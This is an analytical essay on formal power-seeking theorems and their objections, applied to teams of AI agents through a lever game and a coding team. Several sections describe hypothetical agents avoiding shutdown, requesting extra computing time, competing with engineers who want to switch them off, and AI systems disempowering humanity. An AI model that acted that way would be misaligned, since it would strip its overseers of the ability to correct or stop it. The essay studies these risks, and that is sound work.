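Treating the team as one fictitious coordinator doesn't fully solve the problem. The coordinator's states are beliefs, and the reward for a belief is the average of the rewards for the situations it covers. Freely permuting rewards among beliefs may produce rewards that don't match any reward function over actual situations, so the original counting argument doesn't automatically apply. Turner and Tadepalli write that they don't see how to apply their more general theorem to partially observable problems with infinitely many states.

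### Does the team have to be optimal?

Joint training often fails to reach the best joint policy, as the climbing game showed. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*. They consider any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and makes some outcomes more likely than others.

A procedure is n-retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a large one if, for every setting that makes the small set more likely, n different permutations of that setting make the large set more likely. No resulting setting may count twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for such a procedure, at least n times as many permutations of any setting favour the large set as favour the small one.

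For an optimal team that sees everything, the lever game is 3-retargetable from W to X, Y and Z, the outcomes behind the levers. Whenever W is the best outcome, swapping its reward with that of X, Y or Z makes that outcome the best instead. This gives the same three-to-one ratio as before.

A procedure that picks an outcome at random is also retargetable, but one that always picks the same outcome isn't. Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An early deep-learning method called DQN never trains an agent that leaves the first room, so no choice of reward can retarget it to another room. A method that can explore three more rooms can be retargeted. If a key in the first room gives more reward than a sword further on, its agent stays in the first room, but if the two rewards are swapped, it leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better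 training methods are generally more retargetable.

The result also depends on whether the procedure can be retargeted between moves or between final outcomes. Suppose only one of five opening moves keeps an agent alive. A procedure retargetable over moves will usually pick one of the other four, and the agent will die, but a procedure retargetable over final outcomes will usually keep the agent alive.

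For a team, then, the question is whether its outer process would steer it to different outcomes if the engineers changed the metric. Imagine a new team that hasn't yet learned to choose well among X, Y and Z, so it picks one at random. Suppose training makes the agents give up on the levers whenever a random pick pays less on average than W. Let the four outcomes be worth 10, 5, 0 and 0 in some order, which gives 12 permutations:

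| Reward for W | Permutations | Average random pick behind the levers | Optimal team | Team that gives up early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.7 | Takes W | Takes W |
| 5 | 3 | 3.3 | Opens the levers | Takes W |
| 0 | 6 | 5.0 | Opens the levers | Opens the levers |

The optimal team opens the levers under nine permutations and takes W under three. The team that gives up early does each under six, so it has no tendency to open the levers. Giving up early can only make a team less likely to open them, because a random pick from the outcomes behind the levers can't beat W on average unless the best of those outcomes also beats W. Other faults in training could make a team more likely to open the levers, as with the agents that learned to collect keys they couldn't use.

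Workflow search can be retargetable only if it tries designs that lead to the other outcomes. Suppose each workflow the language model proposes has a 1 in 30 chance of opening the levers and taking X, and the same chance for each of Y and Z. All other proposals lead to W. If only X scores higher than W, a search of 20 rounds has a 49 percent chance of trying a workflow that takes X, and a search of 30 rounds has a 64 percent chance.

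Four different rewards have 24 permutations. If the scores contain no noise, the 30-round search will probably open the levers under 18 of them, but the 20-round search will do so under only 12. A longer search can therefore produce a power-seeking tendency even if the language model proposes the same kinds of workflow throughout.

Turner and colleagues also define a version of power that uses the best policy an agent knows instead of the optimal one, so it can reflect what the agent is able to learn. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random among five possible endings has power 1/2. If it learns to reach three of them reliably, its power rises to 3/4, and with all five it rises to 5/6. An engineer could calculate this for a team from the joint policies that training produces. A team stuck at a poor equilibrium would then have less power than a single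 agent in the same environment.

### A known metric and an unknown goal

The fixed metric that rewards only W rules out opening the levers only if the team pursues that metric. Training may have given the team a different goal that led to the same behaviour.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study this possibility for single agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. These functions can assign any reward to situations that never came up in training, because those rewards had no effect on what the agent did.

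The agent then reaches a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar show that most compatible goals favour carrying on:

1. Suppose the agent's goal makes shutdown optimal. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than any state the agent could visit often enough by carrying on.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those other states. The new goal is still compatible with training, because neither state came up there.
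3. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly by carrying on, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

If there are n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That minimum is half for one state and 90 percent for nine. The agent also has to give later rewards enough weight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the argument covers any state the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in.

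Suppose engineers trained the lever team on tasks without levers, intending it to value only W. If none of the four outcomes came up in training, and every compatible goal were equally likely, the team would have a 3/4 chance of opening the levers. So knowing the metric isn't enough to predict what a team will do in a new situation.

But there is little reason to think every compatible goal is equally likely. In the simplified training that Barzdukas and colleagues analyse, the tied policy that was most common at the start increases its lead. A language-model team's starting point comes from human writing and the developer's earlier training, so it is far from a random draw from all possible goals.

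The coding team also fails another of Krakovna and Kramar's conditions, that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training, because a team that avoided shutdown would go on writing programs as it did in training. Swapping rewards might then change which actions were optimal in training, so the swapped goal might no longer be compatible. A team may also have no goal at all. For instance, the coffee shop's two fixed rules would do nothing to prevent a shutdown.

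Training could also produce power-seeking more directly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis, describes an imagined future in which agents train together and learn to value survival, resources and coalitions because these helped them complete tasks. Turner calls the scenario implausibly specific. If it did happen, the agents would seek power because training had rewarded them for it, and explaining this would not require counting reward functions.

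### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems prove too little, even about single agents, to support an argument for catastrophe. Even if power would help with most goals, most agents might not pursue it. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

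Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. For the coding team, asking for more computing time than it needs is likewise very different from taking control of the company's servers.

Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how one counts states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, going there is optimal for most reward functions. Similarly, if W in the lever game were split into nine harmless outcomes with independent rewards, the best outcome would lie behind the levers only 3 times in 12.

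Defenders of the theorem can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case engineers have an easy way to make them harmless. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but then the number of states is not good evidence about what the agent would do.

Turner and Tadepalli's treatment of *Montezuma's Revenge* suggests a partial reply. They let the reward depend only on the items an agent holds, so all screens that show the same items count as one. The same approach would make all of Dreamland's harmless states count as one. But it doesn't help much with the coding team, whose metric only distinguishes passing programs from failing ones. The only other permutation of that metric rewards the team for failing, which takes no extra computing time.

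Finally, Thorstad objects that permutations of an agent's values are irrelevant to how it comes to behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more permutations that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, a capable AI system with imperfect training may have had little chance of acquiring the permuted values.

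The theorem shows that there are more ways to reward opening the levers than leaving them closed, but engineers don't choose a metric at random. If they were ten times as likely to make W the best outcome as each of X, Y and Z, the best outcome would lie behind the levers 3 times in 13, instead of 3 times in 4 if all four were equally likely. Turner and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

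Thorstad is also encouraged by how well language models understand morality. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. In his thesis, Turner answers this kind of argument by distinguishing knowing what people want from acting on it. The distinction matters even more for teams, because Shen and colleagues found that teams built from one Claude model behaved less ethically than single agents built from the same model. One member's refusal in conversation is therefore weak evidence about what the team will do.

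### Power without counting states

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to similar criticisms that Thorstad made in 2024, and to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. His agents work through a decision tree and care only about the final outcome. He defines an agent's power as the set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about. He then asks what a "random agent" would choose, meaning an agent that maximizes expected utility, has unknown goals, and is no more likely to value one outcome than another.

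He compares two options, one of which offers a larger set of lotteries in one of four senses:

| How the larger set relates to the smaller one | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It contains the smaller set and something more | Is more likely to choose the larger set |
| It contains the smaller set with room to spare in every direction | Chooses the larger set with probability 1 |
| It contains a copy of the smaller set with some outcomes swapped | Is at least as likely to choose the larger set |
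| It contains such a copy with room to spare in every direction | Is more likely to choose the larger set |

Plain containment avoids the Dreamland problem because it doesn't depend on how many states each option has. An agent that stays on can often produce the same result as a switched-off agent by doing nothing, so staying on gives it every outcome that shutdown would, and usually more. The same reasoning applies to free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

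In the lever game, suppose W remains available after both agents pull. Opening the levers then can't reduce the team's reward under any metric. If the metric rewards only W, the team gets the same reward whether or not it opens them. This remains true when only A learns which outcome is rewarded, because B can still take W without knowing anything else.

The coding team is in the same position when it can leave spare computing time unused. A policy that requests more time than the tests need scores the same as one that doesn't, so which one the team follows may depend on habits left over from training. A small penalty for computing time would break the tie in favour of requesting less, but it wouldn't deter a team that gained more from extra time than it lost to the penalty.

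Real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney acknowledges that his rankings often don't apply to them. In the earlier version of the lever game, where B has to choose unaided, opening the levers gives the team a 1/3 chance of a win, while leaving them alone guarantees W. Neither lottery contains the other or a copy of it, so his theorems don't apply to this choice.

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can remove all such gaps. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can either eliminate any one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. If the agent likes every outcome but one, eliminating the bad one guarantees an outcome it likes, while raising the probability of a good one gives it a 5/6 chance. If it likes only one outcome, eliminating a bad one gives it a 1/3 chance of getting the good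 one, while raising the good one's probability gives it a 1/2 chance. The better option depends on how many outcomes the agent likes, so an observer who knows nothing about its goals can't predict its choice.

The theorems are more informative about an agent that could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent that maximizes expected utility rates absolute power at least as highly as any other position, and most would take some risk to reach it. In a world of many strong competitors, where pursuing power is dangerous and requires sacrifices, Tarsney expects the theorems to predict relatively little. A coding team confined to a few servers has no realistic route to absolute power. Tarsney also assumes that the agent acts optimally in any situation it meets, which joint training doesn't guarantee.

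### Power among several agents

Everything so far measures the power of the whole team. In a project that Turner mentored, Stavrianos defined each player's power in a game as the best expected reward the player could get if everyone else kept their current strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have.

Stavrianos proves a result about games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. The players' powers add up to at least that total, and they equal it only in equilibrium. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 receives 1 if they match and player 2 receives 1 if they don't. If both always show heads, each has power 1, because player 1 already receives 1 and player 2 could receive 1 by switching to tails. If both choose at random, each has power 1/2. Once the players stop making mistakes that others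 can exploit, one can gain power only if another loses it.

For players with identical rewards, Stavrianos suspected that each player's power would reach its maximum, but didn't prove it. The original lever game, in which both agents see everything, shows that this can't be true at every equilibrium. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a coordinated team can get the best of all four outcomes, which averages 0.8. But it is also an equilibrium for neither agent ever to pull, because neither can change the result alone, and each agent's power is then only 0.5.

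An engineer who measured each member's power separately would miss the extra power that the pair could gain by coordinating. Adding up the members' powers can instead overstate the team's power. If each agent pulls whenever opening the levers would help, each has power 0.8, for a total of 1.6, but the team still has only 0.8.

The members also don't have to compete for this power. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't give way.

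A shared reward gives members little reason to compete with each other for computing time, but the team can still compete with other teams, or with engineers who want to switch it off. Sharing a reward also removes a possible check on each member, because no member gains by stopping another from acquiring more than its share. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others.

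### Crowds with different goals

An average over reward functions may describe a large group of teams better than it describes a single team whose metric is known. Suppose 100 separate teams play the lever game, and each of the four outcomes scores highest on 25 teams' metrics. Then 75 of the teams will open their levers if their joint policies are optimal. A claim about "most reward functions" is then a claim about most of these teams, and an observer can use it without knowing any particular team's metric.

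A group that votes could show an even stronger tendency. Suppose each member has its own random rewards for the four outcomes and votes to open the levers if its favourite is behind them. A single member votes to open them 75 percent of the time. A majority does so 84 percent of the time in a group of three and 97 percent of the time in a group of eleven. This is the best argument that diverse groups converge on means that are useful for many ends, since members who disagree about ends can still agree to keep options open.

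But these members ignore what happens after the vote. The group still has to choose among X, Y and Z, and if the group is large, each member has little influence over that choice. If the choice is effectively random, a member should vote to open the levers only if the average of the three outcomes is better for it than W. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1, this happens exactly half the time, so the tendency disappears.

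The argument is stronger for resources that a crowd can divide. If a hundred teams share a server, each can use its part of any extra computing time for its own metric, so they can all support buying more without agreeing on what to do with it. In his thesis, Turner imagines another future in which thousands of narrow AI systems compete for people's attention and resources until humanity has lost control of its future. None of those systems has to pursue power over humanity for this to happen. How far real systems would converge depends on the metrics that companies give them, which are likely to be much more alike than random reward functions.
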